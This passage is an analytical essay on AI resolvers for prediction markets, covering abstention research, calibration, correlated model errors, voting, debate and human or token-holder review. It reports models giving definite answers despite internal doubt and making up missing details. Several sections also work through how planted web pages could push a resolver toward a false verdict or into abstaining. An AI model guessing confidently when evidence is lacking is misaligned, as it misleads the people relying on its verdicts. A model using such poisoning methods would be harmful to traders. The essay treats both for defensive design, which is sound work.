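*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models follow a rule like this. A correct answer earned one point, an abstention earned nothing, and an error lost λ points. If c is the probability that the answer is correct, the expected score from answering is positive only if c − λ(1 − c) > 0, which means c must be above λ/(1 + λ). A penalty of 9 gives the 90% threshold again, and a penalty of 100 raises it to about 99%.

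The prompt stated the penalty, but the models kept answering almost every question even as the penalty rose to 100. This happened even on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions that they usually got wrong. Telling them to decide whether to answer based on their own confidence made almost no difference.

Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, came closer to the problem of a void question. They deleted the correct option from each of 1,118 multiple-choice maths problems and told nine models to pick an option or, if none was valid, abstain. GPT-5 still picked an invalid option 11.6% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 20.7%, and GPT-4.1-nano, the worst of the nine, 52.2%. Lack of knowledge explains little of this, since Claude still picked an invalid option in 19.4% of cases on problems it had solved every time when the correct option was available.

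A resolver faces a similar situation when a market's list of outcomes omits what happened. Its task may be harder, because a model can solve a maths problem and see that the answer isn't listed, but a resolver can't tell from a market question that an agency will never publish a figure. Kim and Jung also tested two of the models, which picked an invalid option 47% and 40% of the time, on 340 questions from a mix of subjects. These questions differed from the maths problems in other ways too, such as having fewer options.

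The wording of the instructions mattered more than the size of the penalty. When the prompt gave only the scoring rule, Gemini 3.0 Flash picked an invalid option on 31.2% of the problems it had reliably solved. An explicit instruction to abstain if no option was valid reduced this to 9.1%. Raising the penalty from half a point to two points had little effect on most models. But a correct answer was worth four points, so even with the largest penalty, a model needed only 33% confidence to justify answering, far below what a resolver would need. Wang and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that models don't respond to steep penalties.

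*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier and broader test of 20 models on over 35,000 questions that they should not answer definitively. Some questions left out a necessary detail, some had a false premise, and others concerned events after the model's training. Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning declined 24% less often on average than the versions without it, and they often made up the missing details. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and o1, are now old, but Kim and Jung's results suggest that newer ones still have the problem.

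The models' written reasoning often contained doubts, but their final answers were definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones. A platform could therefore search a resolver's written reasoning for doubts before settling a market. This would produce false alarms, because Kirichenko and colleagues also found doubts in the reasoning on questions that had good answers, especially in a model trained to critique its own work. They had more success with a system prompt that listed the situations in which a model should decline to answer, which increased abstention without causing many more unnecessary refusals.

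### Why guessing pays

Models may guess because the tests that developers compete on reward guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that if a test gives one point for a correct answer and none otherwise, any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for declining to answer and one gave partial credit. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) makes the same argument about four older benchmarks.

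Kalai and colleagues propose stating the required confidence t in each test question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error. If t is 90%, the deduction is 9 points. This is the same rule as the one with penalties of 1 for abstaining and 10 for an error, because adding one point to every outcome turns scores of 0, −1 and −10 into +1, 0 and −9.

The published tests of resolvers also reward guessing. Neither Chainlink's test nor Kota's gave any credit for declining to answer, and UMA's bot appears to score lower overall because it sometimes declines. A platform that chose its resolver by overall accuracy would prefer one that guessed in those cases and was sometimes right.

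The rewards used in training also set a confidence threshold for abstaining, even if nobody chose it. *TIAR* (2026) analyses a scheme that gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Under this scheme, abstaining earns a higher expected reward only when the model's confidence in its answer is below 50%. On a valid Yes/No question, the likelier answer always has at least a 50% chance of being correct, so a model that learned the rule perfectly would never abstain.

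Raising the penalty for wrong answers can produce a model that answers almost everything or one that stops answering. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a small model on school maths problems. The model began with about 70% accuracy, which made the break-even penalty 2.34. Above that, it would initially score better by abstaining on everything than by answering everything. With a penalty 25% above break-even, the model still answered 94% of the problems after training, because its accuracy had improved quickly enough to make answering worthwhile again. With a penalty four times the break-even level, answering required about 90% accuracy. The model reached only about 80% and stopped answering during training.

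A resolver needs to answer some questions and decline others. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that giving models a moderate reward for "I don't know" reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

### Declining on the model's behalf

A platform could use a simple program, rather than the model, to withhold the verdict when the model's stated confidence is below the threshold. Wang and colleagues tried this on Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 or more, and it improved the scores of all ten models they list. GPT-5-nano's average score, scaled to the size of the penalty, rose from −0.688 to −0.004.

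All ten scores were still below zero, the score a model would get by abstaining on every question. The models were too confident for the rule to work well. Gemini 3 Flash stated an average confidence of 89%, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was about 50 percentage points. A resolver is usually right, so its confidence may be less misleading than the models' confidence was on this exam.

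*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents were overconfident with all three of the methods it tested. Their confidence was still useful for ranking cases from more to less certain, but not as a probability. A platform could correct for this by checking past verdicts. If verdicts stated with 95% confidence were right only 85% of the time, a stated 95% should be treated as 85%.

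Even accurate confidence figures may not show which verdicts to withhold. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a model can be perfectly calibrated while giving the same confidence every time. For example, a resolver that is right on 83% of questions might state 83% confidence on every one. With a 90% threshold, it would decline every question, including the easy ones.

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that training search agents for calibration made their stated confidence more accurate, while their answers remained about as accurate as before. The improvement also carried over to less familiar questions. But in the tests with a local search engine, the agents searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which is much tidier than the news on the day a market closes.

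### What wrong verdicts do to forecasters' scores

When a forced verdict is wrong, it also distorts forecasters' Brier scores, where lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to many events and 90% of them happen. With correct verdicts, the average score is

0.9 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.1 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.090

Suppose the resolver flips 5% of the verdicts at random. The share recorded as Yes is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 86%. The same forecasts now score 0.86 × 0.01 + 0.14 × 0.81, or 0.122. A rival who gave every event 86% would score 0.120 and win, although the first forecaster had the right probability. With correct verdicts, the rival would have scored 0.092 and lost.

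Random errors therefore reward underconfidence. If the true probability is q and the resolver flips a share e of the verdicts at random, the forecast with the best expected score is q + e(1 − 2q), which is closer to 50% than q is. A forecaster who reports q scores worse on average, by e(1 − 2q)², than they would if no verdicts were flipped. With 5% of verdicts flipped, the average score of a 99% forecast worsens from about 0.010 to about 0.058, while that of a 50% forecast doesn't change.

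For comparison, the scores of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 differed by only 0.015 in the test by Bosse and colleagues. Wrong verdicts affect every forecaster, so they distort the differences between forecasters less than the scores themselves. However, they penalise bold forecasters more than cautious ones.

If most of the resolver's errors are false Noes, forecasters will look too inclined to predict Yes. The models that Bosse and colleagues tested gave average forecasts between 37% and 42%, while the resolver recorded Yes on 29% of questions. If all of the resolver's estimated 4.9% of errors were false Noes, the true share of Yes would be about 34%, and the resolver would account for about 5 points of the 8 to 13 point gap. Bosse and colleagues attribute the gap to a bias in the forecasters, and they are probably right, since the expert's sample contained one wrong Yes and one wrong No.

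A model trained on these verdicts would learn how often the resolver returns Yes, which may differ from how often events happen. In the example of 1,000 poorly covered questions, 30% of the events happen, but a resolver forced to choose returns Yes on only 9% of the questions.

Abstention can distort the record even more. If the resolver abstains on the 910 questions where it finds nothing, and researchers then drop those questions, every remaining answer is Yes. A forecaster who gave 100% to every question would get a perfect score. If the resolver instead records a 23% probability for each of the 910, the average over the full set is 30%, the true rate. But setting that probability accurately requires knowing how often the search misses an event. If nobody knows that, people would have to resolve the abstentions, or at least a random sample.

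### The case for forcing a choice

A forced choice limits how long traders wait for their money. A market has to pay someone eventually, and traders can't use the money tied up in their contracts until it does. A vote by UMA's token holders already takes days, and a resolver that could keep declining to answer might hold up the money much longer.

A forced choice also gives losing traders less to fight over. Suppose one trader pays 80 cents for a Yes contract, another pays 20 cents for the matching No, and the event doesn't happen. Under a No verdict, the first trader loses 80 cents. If the question can be annulled and annulment means refunds, the first trader could get that money back, and the second would lose an 80-cent profit. That gives the losing side a good reason to search the rules for flaws, including ones that had no effect on the result. Bosse and colleagues asked their resolver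 to imagine this kind of bettor.

An option to abstain can also make a resolver easier to attack. Suppose a model gives No a 97% chance based on the genuine evidence, or odds of about 32 to 1. If the model must choose Yes or No, an attacker has to plant pages that shift those odds by a factor of more than 32 to get a Yes. If the model abstains whenever its confidence is below 90%, the attacker can make it abstain by pushing the odds below 9 to 1, which takes a shift of just under a factor of 4.

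Finally, the rules can define No to cover missing evidence. If a contract resolves Yes only when the named source confirms the event by a certain date, and No otherwise, then No is correct whenever that confirmation is absent. Traders can allow for this before they bet. However, the contract then measures whether the source confirmed the event rather than whether it happened, which was the distinction at issue in the dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale. The resolver still has to check the source.

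These are good arguments for requiring a final answer from the whole settlement process, but they don't show that the model has to give it. If the model abstained and passed the question to people who had to choose, losing traders and attackers would gain a delay but no refund. Void questions are the exception, because they have no correct option for people to find.

### What to return instead

The main alternatives to Yes and No pay traders differently. The table uses the same two traders, one who paid 80 cents for Yes and one who paid 20 cents for No.

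| Result | Yes trader gets | No trader gets | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annulment with refunds | 80 cents | 20 cents | Void questions | The losing side gains from an annulment |
| 50–50 payout | 50 cents | 50 cents | A genuine tie | Holders of cheap contracts gain from doubt |
| "Too early" | Nothing yet | Nothing yet | Events or reports still to come | Money stays locked up |
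| Payout at a published probability of 70% | 70 cents | 30 cents | Evidence that will stay uncertain | The probability may be wrong |

Annulment is the most accurate result for a void question, but refunds are difficult once contracts have changed hands. Suppose one trader buys Yes for 20 cents while another buys No for 80, so the market holds $1. The first trader then sells the Yes contract to a third person for 80 cents. Refunding the two current holders what they paid would take $1.60. Paying everyone the closing price, which Gaspar describes as Delphi's rule, avoids the shortfall as long as the Yes and No prices add up to $1, but it gives traders a reason to push the price just before the close.

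A 50–50 payout is fair when two people share a title, as in the chess championship, but it can greatly overpay anyone holding contracts on an unlikely outcome. If an attacker buys n contracts at c dollars each and has a probability s of causing an even split, which pays 50 cents a contract, the expected trading profit is n(0.5s − c). At 3 cents a contract, the attack breaks even with a 6% chance of success, before other costs. A refund would return only the 3 cents paid for each contract.

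UMA's bot can already answer "Too early", which Kota praises as a principled form of abstention. This answer suits his question about Medicaid cuts better than the one about the S&P 500, where the period had already ended and the resolver needed better data, not more time. The bot also falls back on "Too early" when its answers keep failing its checks, so the answer is ambiguous, like a forced No. It can mean that the event is still pending or that the resolver couldn't settle the question.

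A published probability shows how strong the evidence is, which makes it the most useful result for researchers who score or train forecasters. Basing payments on it is riskier, because someone who holds 100,000 contracts gains $1,000 for every percentage point by which a false report moves the probability, even if the report isn't enough to reverse the verdict. A single probability also can't describe a void question, so the resolver would have to report separately the probability that the question is valid.

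The resolver could also give its reason for declining, such as "sources conflict", "nothing found", "event pending" or "no valid answer". Depending on the reason, the platform could then send the question to a reviewer, run a new search, wait or annul the market. Kim and Jung's results suggest that the prompt should name "no valid answer" as a possibility, because an explicit instruction reduced invalid choices much more than a larger penalty did.

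## Can several models or human reviewers catch the errors?

If one model can't be trusted with a question, a platform can also ask other models or a person. This catches the first model's errors only if the others tend to make different mistakes.

Voting shows how much depends on this. Suppose three models are each right with probability p, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has probability

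p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

At p = 0.82, roughly the accuracy of each of Kota's models, a majority vote would be correct 91.4% of the time if the models erred independently. Kota observed 82.93%. The majority was wrong on 203 of his 1,189 questions, compared with about 102 expected from independent models.

The difference comes from questions that all three models got wrong. If their errors had been independent, they would have coincided on about 7 questions. The three models agreed on 978 questions and were right on 88.34% of them, so they gave the same wrong answer on about 114.

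Kota measures how much two models' errors overlap by marking each answer 1 if it was wrong and 0 if it was right, then correlating the two models' marks across all the questions. A correlation of 0 means that one model's errors don't help predict the other's, and 1 means that both fail on exactly the same questions. The three pairs of models had correlations of 0.53, 0.58 and 0.69, with the highest between DeepSeek and Llama. Llama was wrong on 19% of all the questions, but on 77% of the ones DeepSeek got wrong.

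The models split on 211 questions, and the majority was right on 122 of them (57.82%), outvoting a single mistaken model. On the other 89, it outvoted a single correct one. This sometimes happened on election questions, where the best single model got 95.0% right and the vote got only 91.3%. Kota suggests giving each model more weight in the subjects where it has done well. But the gap on elections is three questions out of 80, and weights based on differences that small would mostly reflect luck, a risk he acknowledges.

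Weighting the votes by confidence made little difference. It changed the majority's verdict on eight questions, seven of them for the better.

### Would other models make different mistakes?

Models other than Kota's also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices among them would have matched a third of the time. In a larger set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

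Choosing models from different companies only slightly reduces their tendency to make the same errors. In the set of 71 models, two from the same company agreed on their errors about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. Accuracy mattered more, with agreement rising by about 5 points for each standard deviation increase in a model's accuracy. Accurate models tended to make the same mistakes even when their developers and sizes differed. A platform that replaces all three of its models with more accurate ones should therefore get fewer errors, but the models may share a larger proportion of those that remain.

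The 60% figure doesn't carry over directly to a Yes/No market, where two models that are both wrong on a question always give the same answer. The relevant quantity there is how often models are wrong on the same question, which Kota's correlations measure.

The same problem affects a model that reviews another model's verdicts. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models and found that this method overrated models less accurate than the grader, especially those from the same company. It marked a wrong answer as correct whenever the grader had made the same mistake.

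Adding more models doesn't remove the overlap in their errors either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of its legal questions right, while the best model alone got 90.5%. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a platform can't use that without knowing which model is right on each question. Picking the best model in advance requires a test with reliable reference answers, which market questions often lack.

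### When every model reads the same pages

The models in Kota's system have similar tendencies and also work from the same bundle of evidence. If that bundle lacks the page that matters, as it did on the Glen Powell question, adding a fourth or fifth model won't uncover it.

If 10% of bundles would mislead any model, and each model errs independently on 9% of the rest, one model is right about 82% of the time and a vote of three about 88%. Adding more models could not raise accuracy above 90%, because voting can't correct a mistake that every model makes. Kota's vote did worse than this example, so his models must also share errors on bundles that wouldn't mislead every model. On the Medicaid question, for instance, they had the relevant figures but all treated the lack of confirmation as a No.

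Voting can make a planted page more effective when all the models read the same bundle of evidence. If each of three models accepts the page with probability b, independently of the others, the majority accepts it with probability b²(3 − 2b). A fake that convinces one model 20% of the time convinces the majority about 10% of the time. At 50%, voting makes no difference. At 80%, the majority accepts the fake about 90% of the time.

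Kota suggests that disagreement could expose such an attack, since a page that fools only two of the three models produces a split vote, which can go to a person. In the 80% example, 43% of the successful attacks would fool only two models, and the rest would fool all three. Real models tend to be misled together, so the share of attacks that produce a split vote would probably be smaller.

Separate searches would offer more protection. Suppose the planted page turns up in one search out of four and fools each model that sees it 80% of the time. The fake answer then wins about 22% of majority votes if the models share one set of search results, and about 10% if each model runs its own search and the results are independent. Search engines often return the same pages for similar queries, so the true figure would lie between the two.

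In the resolver built by Bosse and colleagues, each agent searches separately, but the three Gemini agents are copies of one model. They disagreed on 131 questions (8.7%), about half the rate among Kota's models. The Claude tiebreaker overrode the Gemini majority on 26% of those questions, so it changed at most about 34 verdicts. Bosse and colleagues don't report how many of these changes were correct.

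Claude reviews only the questions on which the three Gemini agents disagree, so it can't catch a mistake they all make. Bosse and colleagues acknowledge that voting can't eliminate such failures. They checked 100 random questions, but only about nine of those would have been disputed, too few to show whether errors are more common among disputed or unanimous questions. Also sending Claude a random sample of the unanimous questions would give a rough estimate of how many errors the vote misses.

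### Did debate make the models worse?

In Kota's test, accuracy was 76.11% after the models debated, about seven percentage points lower than when they voted without debating. Debate can show a model a page it overlooked, but Kota blames the lower accuracy on what he calls persuasive error propagation, in which a correct model changes its answer in response to a confident but mistaken one.

His own figures don't support that explanation. The models gave 3,567 first answers and revised only 88 of them, changing 45 from correct to wrong and 43 from wrong to correct. The debate therefore reduced the number of correct answers by two, far too few to explain a drop of seven points.

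Undoing the revisions gives each model's accuracy before the debate.

| Model | Tested alone | Debate run, first answer | Debate run, final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model | 82.34% | 75.2% | 74.35% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 82.42% | 76.2% | 76.70% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.24% | 76.2% | 76.37% |

The models were already five to seven points worse before they saw one another's answers. Of the debate run's 284 errors, 198 were on questions where all three models agreed from the start.

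Something else must have differed between the two runs. The prompts in Kota's appendix differ, although he describes the first round as identical to the independent test. The debate prompt includes the instruction to decide "based only on the evidence provided" and presents the sources as reputable. The instruction could make a model less likely to answer Yes without explicit confirmation, and presenting the sources as reputable could make it more likely to rely on a poor page. Neither effect has been tested. The searches may also have returned different pages, and Kota's direct comparison of the two runs covers only 1,170 of the 1,189 questions. Random variation is an unlikely cause, because all three models got worse by a similar amount.

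Kota also argues that debate made the most independent model less accurate. The OpenAI model, whose errors overlapped least with the others', changed 26 correct answers to wrong ones and 16 wrong answers to correct ones. This fits his explanation that correct models in the minority switched to the majority's answer, but if both kinds of change were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in six.

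So the data show that this debate didn't help, but not that it did harm. They are also little evidence about freer debates, because Kota's prompt told the models to change an answer only if they found a specific factual error or had overlooked specific evidence. Kota contrasts his result with an earlier experiment in which debate raised accuracy in arithmetic from about 70% to 95%. He argues that the results differ because a model can check a calculation step by step but can't check an interpretation of ambiguous evidence that way. He may be right, but his experiment is a weak test of this explanation because 97.5% of answers stayed the same. A better test would use the same prompt and evidence for both methods and compare the majority vote before and after the discussion.

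Debate makes agreement less informative. When the three models agreed from the start, they were right 80% of the time, compared with 57% on the 58 questions where they agreed only after debate. A platform that uses agreement as a sign of reliability should therefore record each model's answer before the debate begins.

### Which questions to send to a person

The remaining option is escalation, or passing doubtful questions to a human reviewer. Coverage is the share of questions that the automatic resolver still settles. Kota decides which questions are doubtful by checking whether his three models agree and how confident they are on average.

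If the models only have to agree, 82.3% of questions are settled automatically, with 88.34% accuracy. If their average confidence must also be above 0.91, the share settled automatically falls to 47.4% and accuracy rises to 97.87%. The table shows these results as errors and hours of work, assuming each review takes the 13 minutes that Bosse and colleagues measured on their own questions.

| Settled automatically | Questions settled | Errors among them | Questions sent to people | Model errors among those | Hours of review |
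|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,189 | 203 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unanimous answers | 978 | 114 | 211 | 89 | 46 |
| Unanimous and confident answers | 563 | 12 | 626 | 191 | 136 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1,189 | 203 | 258 |

Reviewing only the questions on which the models disagree would miss more than half of the errors, since the models were unanimous on 114 of the 203. Even if people resolved every split question correctly, the whole system would be right only 90.4% of the time. Of the 114 unanimous errors, 102 fell below the confidence threshold, so checking low-confidence answers would catch them. However, reviewers would have to go through 626 questions, 435 of which the models had already answered correctly.

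On split questions, confidence is useless. The majority was right 56.5% of the time when the models were confident and 58.2% when they weren't.

The 97.87% accuracy will probably not hold exactly on new questions. Kota set the threshold at the median confidence of the same 1,189 questions on which he measured accuracy, whereas a platform would have to set it before seeing the questions. The problem is milder because he didn't search for the threshold that gave the best result. Twelve errors in 563 is also a small count, consistent with a true error rate from about 1.2% to 3.7%, and many of the questions come in pairs from the same market. A new version of a model may also report confidence on a different scale, in which case 0.91 would no longer mean the same thing.

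The rule has a more serious weakness if someone is trying to deceive the resolver. A convincing fake in a shared bundle could produce three confident, matching answers, which the rule accepts without review.

The benefit also depends on how accurate the reviewers are. On the 626 questions that go to people, the models' majority answer was right 69.5% of the time, so reviewers who did no better would add cost without improving accuracy. If reviewers were right 90% of the time, the system would reach 93.7% accuracy overall, and if they were always right, it would reach 99.0%. No one has measured how accurate people are on these questions, which are the harder half of the set.

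Reviewers may miss more errors if they see the models' reasoning before reaching their own verdict. Kota cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations from an AI system made people more likely to accept its advice, whether or not the advice was right. Reviewers should therefore probably read the criteria and the evidence and write down a verdict before looking at the models' reasoning.

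### Voters who have bet on the result

Most of what outsiders know about human rulings on prediction markets concerns UMA, because a blockchain records its votes. In a May 2026 investigation, The Wall Street Journal matched those records with Polymarket accounts and linked at least 60% of the voters active in the previous year to an account. In nearly one in five disputes, a voter had a stake. Both figures are minimums, since voters can bet from accounts that nobody has connected to their tokens.

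The votes are also concentrated, with the ten largest wallets casting more than half of them in most disputes. *Deväť krypto veľrýb ovláda sporné stávky na Polymarkete za miliardy dolárov*, XTB's Slovak summary of a separate Bloomberg analysis, reports that more than 6,400 accounts took part in at least one dispute over three years, but nine wallets supplied about half of the votes. Those nine nearly always voted the same way and were almost always on the winning side.

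The nine may have that record because they recognise correct answers or because they hold so many votes. UMA's rules make it hard to tell which, because they penalise voting with the minority. A small holder therefore does best by voting the way they expect the large holders to vote, even when they think the large holders are wrong. UMA's voters also argue their cases on the chat platform Discord before they vote, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of separate judgments would be, as with models that have read each other's answers.

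Some bettors try to influence voters directly. DL News saw chat logs in which a UMA token holder said that prominent Polymarket bettors often asked for votes that matched their bets. In April 2026, UMA.rocks, a service to which token holders delegate their votes, removed a member of its voting committee over allegations that he had manipulated markets. The member, known as Scout, denied this but told the Journal that he routinely bet on disputes he also voted on.

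Scout defends the practice, saying that voters with no money at stake spend "five minutes max" on a dispute, while those who have bet on it are motivated to research it properly. Bettors probably know more about a contract than most token holders. But they are motivated to find evidence for the side they bet on, and they could submit that evidence without having a vote.

Risk Labs, the foundation that oversees UMA, rejects the criticism. Its spokesman, James Fry, told the Journal that the foundation had never seen credible evidence of manipulation and that the complaints came from a small number of traders who had lost money. Polymarket's spokeswoman said that only 0.2% of the platform's contracts lead to a UMA vote and that the system spreads authority instead of giving it to a single decision maker.

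The 0.2% is a share of contracts, and disputed contracts can be large. Bloomberg's *Nine Crypto Whales Dominate Polymarket Disputes Worth Billions* counts 230 contracts that went through the dispute process in April 2026, up from 79 six months earlier. Those 230 had over $1 billion in trading between them. Fry is right that a financial stake doesn't prove manipulation, but a court would not let a judge hear a case the judge had bet on, even if no one could prove that the bet changed the ruling.

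None of the published figures shows how often a conflict of interest changed a result. A voter with a stake may have held few tokens or voted against their own bet. Researchers could use the same records to check whether voters who held Yes contracts chose Yes more often than voters with no position in the same dispute.

### The Ukraine minerals ruling

Critics most often cite a case from March 2025. Crypto Valley Journal reports that a single actor used 25% of the voting power to settle a $7 million contract in a questionable way. The date and size match Polymarket's contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. That contract settled as Yes, but the two governments did not sign a deal until 30 April.

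Negotiations were still going on when the month ended. If the terms were still open, there was no agreement, even in principle, and Yes was the wrong verdict. A lenient reader could count an agreement in principle because the contract's wording was about agreeing, which can mean less than signing, and governments often announce that they have agreed on terms before anyone signs.

The large holder had a quarter of the votes and needed a third of the rest to reach a majority. Some of those other voters may have honestly read the contract the same way, while others may have expected the large holder to win and joined to avoid the penalty for being in the minority. The final tally doesn't distinguish between them, so the case is stronger evidence that the system can be captured than that one person captured it.

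An AI resolver would not have had a bet on the minerals deal, and a simple search at the end of March would have found reports of continuing talks. That doesn't mean a model would be more accurate than UMA's voters in general, and a test that scores models against UMA's own rulings can't show whether it would be.

### Staff, panels and appeals

A platform's own staff can also decide disputes, as Polymarket's did until early 2022, when the company reached a settlement with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and handed the job to UMA's token holders. According to The Wall Street Journal, relying on a scattered group of token holders also supported Polymarket's argument that it operated outside US regulation. The choice of a token vote therefore reflected legal strategy as well as any view about accuracy.

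The main arrangements differ in cost, delay and conflicts of interest.

| Who decides | Cost | Delay | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One staff member | About 13 minutes of work, up to 55 for a hard question | Short, if there are enough staff | The platform rules on its own contracts |
| Three independent reviewers | About three times as much | Until the slowest reviewer finishes | Reviewers could bet secretly, and the platform pays them |
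| UMA's token holders | Little for the platform, but many people's time | 48 to 96 hours, plus the challenge windows | Voters may own the contracts |
| An appeal after any of these | A further review, only for contested rulings | A second round | Losing traders gain from delay |

The Defiant explains that traders can challenge a proposed resolution twice before it goes to a vote of the token holders. Two-hour challenge windows delay the vote by at most a few hours, but with two-day windows the whole process could take eight days.

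Staff review is the cheapest and quickest option, and an exchange can forbid its employees to trade and dismiss those who do. But the platform wrote the rules, earns money from the trading and may want to avoid angering its largest customers. It is unknown whether Kalshi's staff are more accurate than UMA's voters, and Kota's test can't show it because it treated the staff's rulings as correct.

An independent panel would remove most of the conflict if its members had no positions in the market, gave their names to the platform and ruled before they saw one another's answers. If each were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority of three would be right 97.2% of the time. But reviewers, like models, will share some of their mistakes if they all read the same file with the same misleading article at the top, so each should do their own search.

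Appeals can achieve much of the same improvement with fewer reviews. Suppose a reviewer and a separate appeals reviewer are each wrong on 10% of questions, and traders appeal against 80% of the wrong rulings and 10% of the right ones. The appeals reviewer then hears 17% of the questions, and the final error rate falls to 3.7%, compared with 2.8% for a panel that reviews every question three times. This depends on traders appealing mostly when the ruling is wrong. If appeals are free, the losing side will always file one. A bond that traders forfeit if the appeal fails would discourage this, but it would also discourage people like Garrick Wilhelm, who had only $567 at stake in the ceasefire market.

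Polymarket has no formal appeal against a UMA vote, but according to the Journal it has overruled UMA on rare occasions. That gives traders some protection against an indefensible ruling, but Polymarket has not published its grounds for stepping in, so they can't tell when to expect it. Trading during a vote is also a problem because, as XTB notes, people can bet millions on which way the largest token holders seem to be leaning.

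The process may soon change. Shayne Coplan, Polymarket's founder, called dispute resolution "messy" in March 2026 and promised improvements. XTB reports that Eigen Labs, which was due to help with a redesign, later paused its work. But according to The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026), Polymarket announced a new version of its software on 5 October that can take resolutions from UMA, Chainlink or other sources. Polymarket has tentatively scheduled it for new markets from 2 November. It could then settle a price contract from a data feed and use a different source for a contract on a ceasefire. Polymarket didn't say in the announcement who would rule on disputed contracts.
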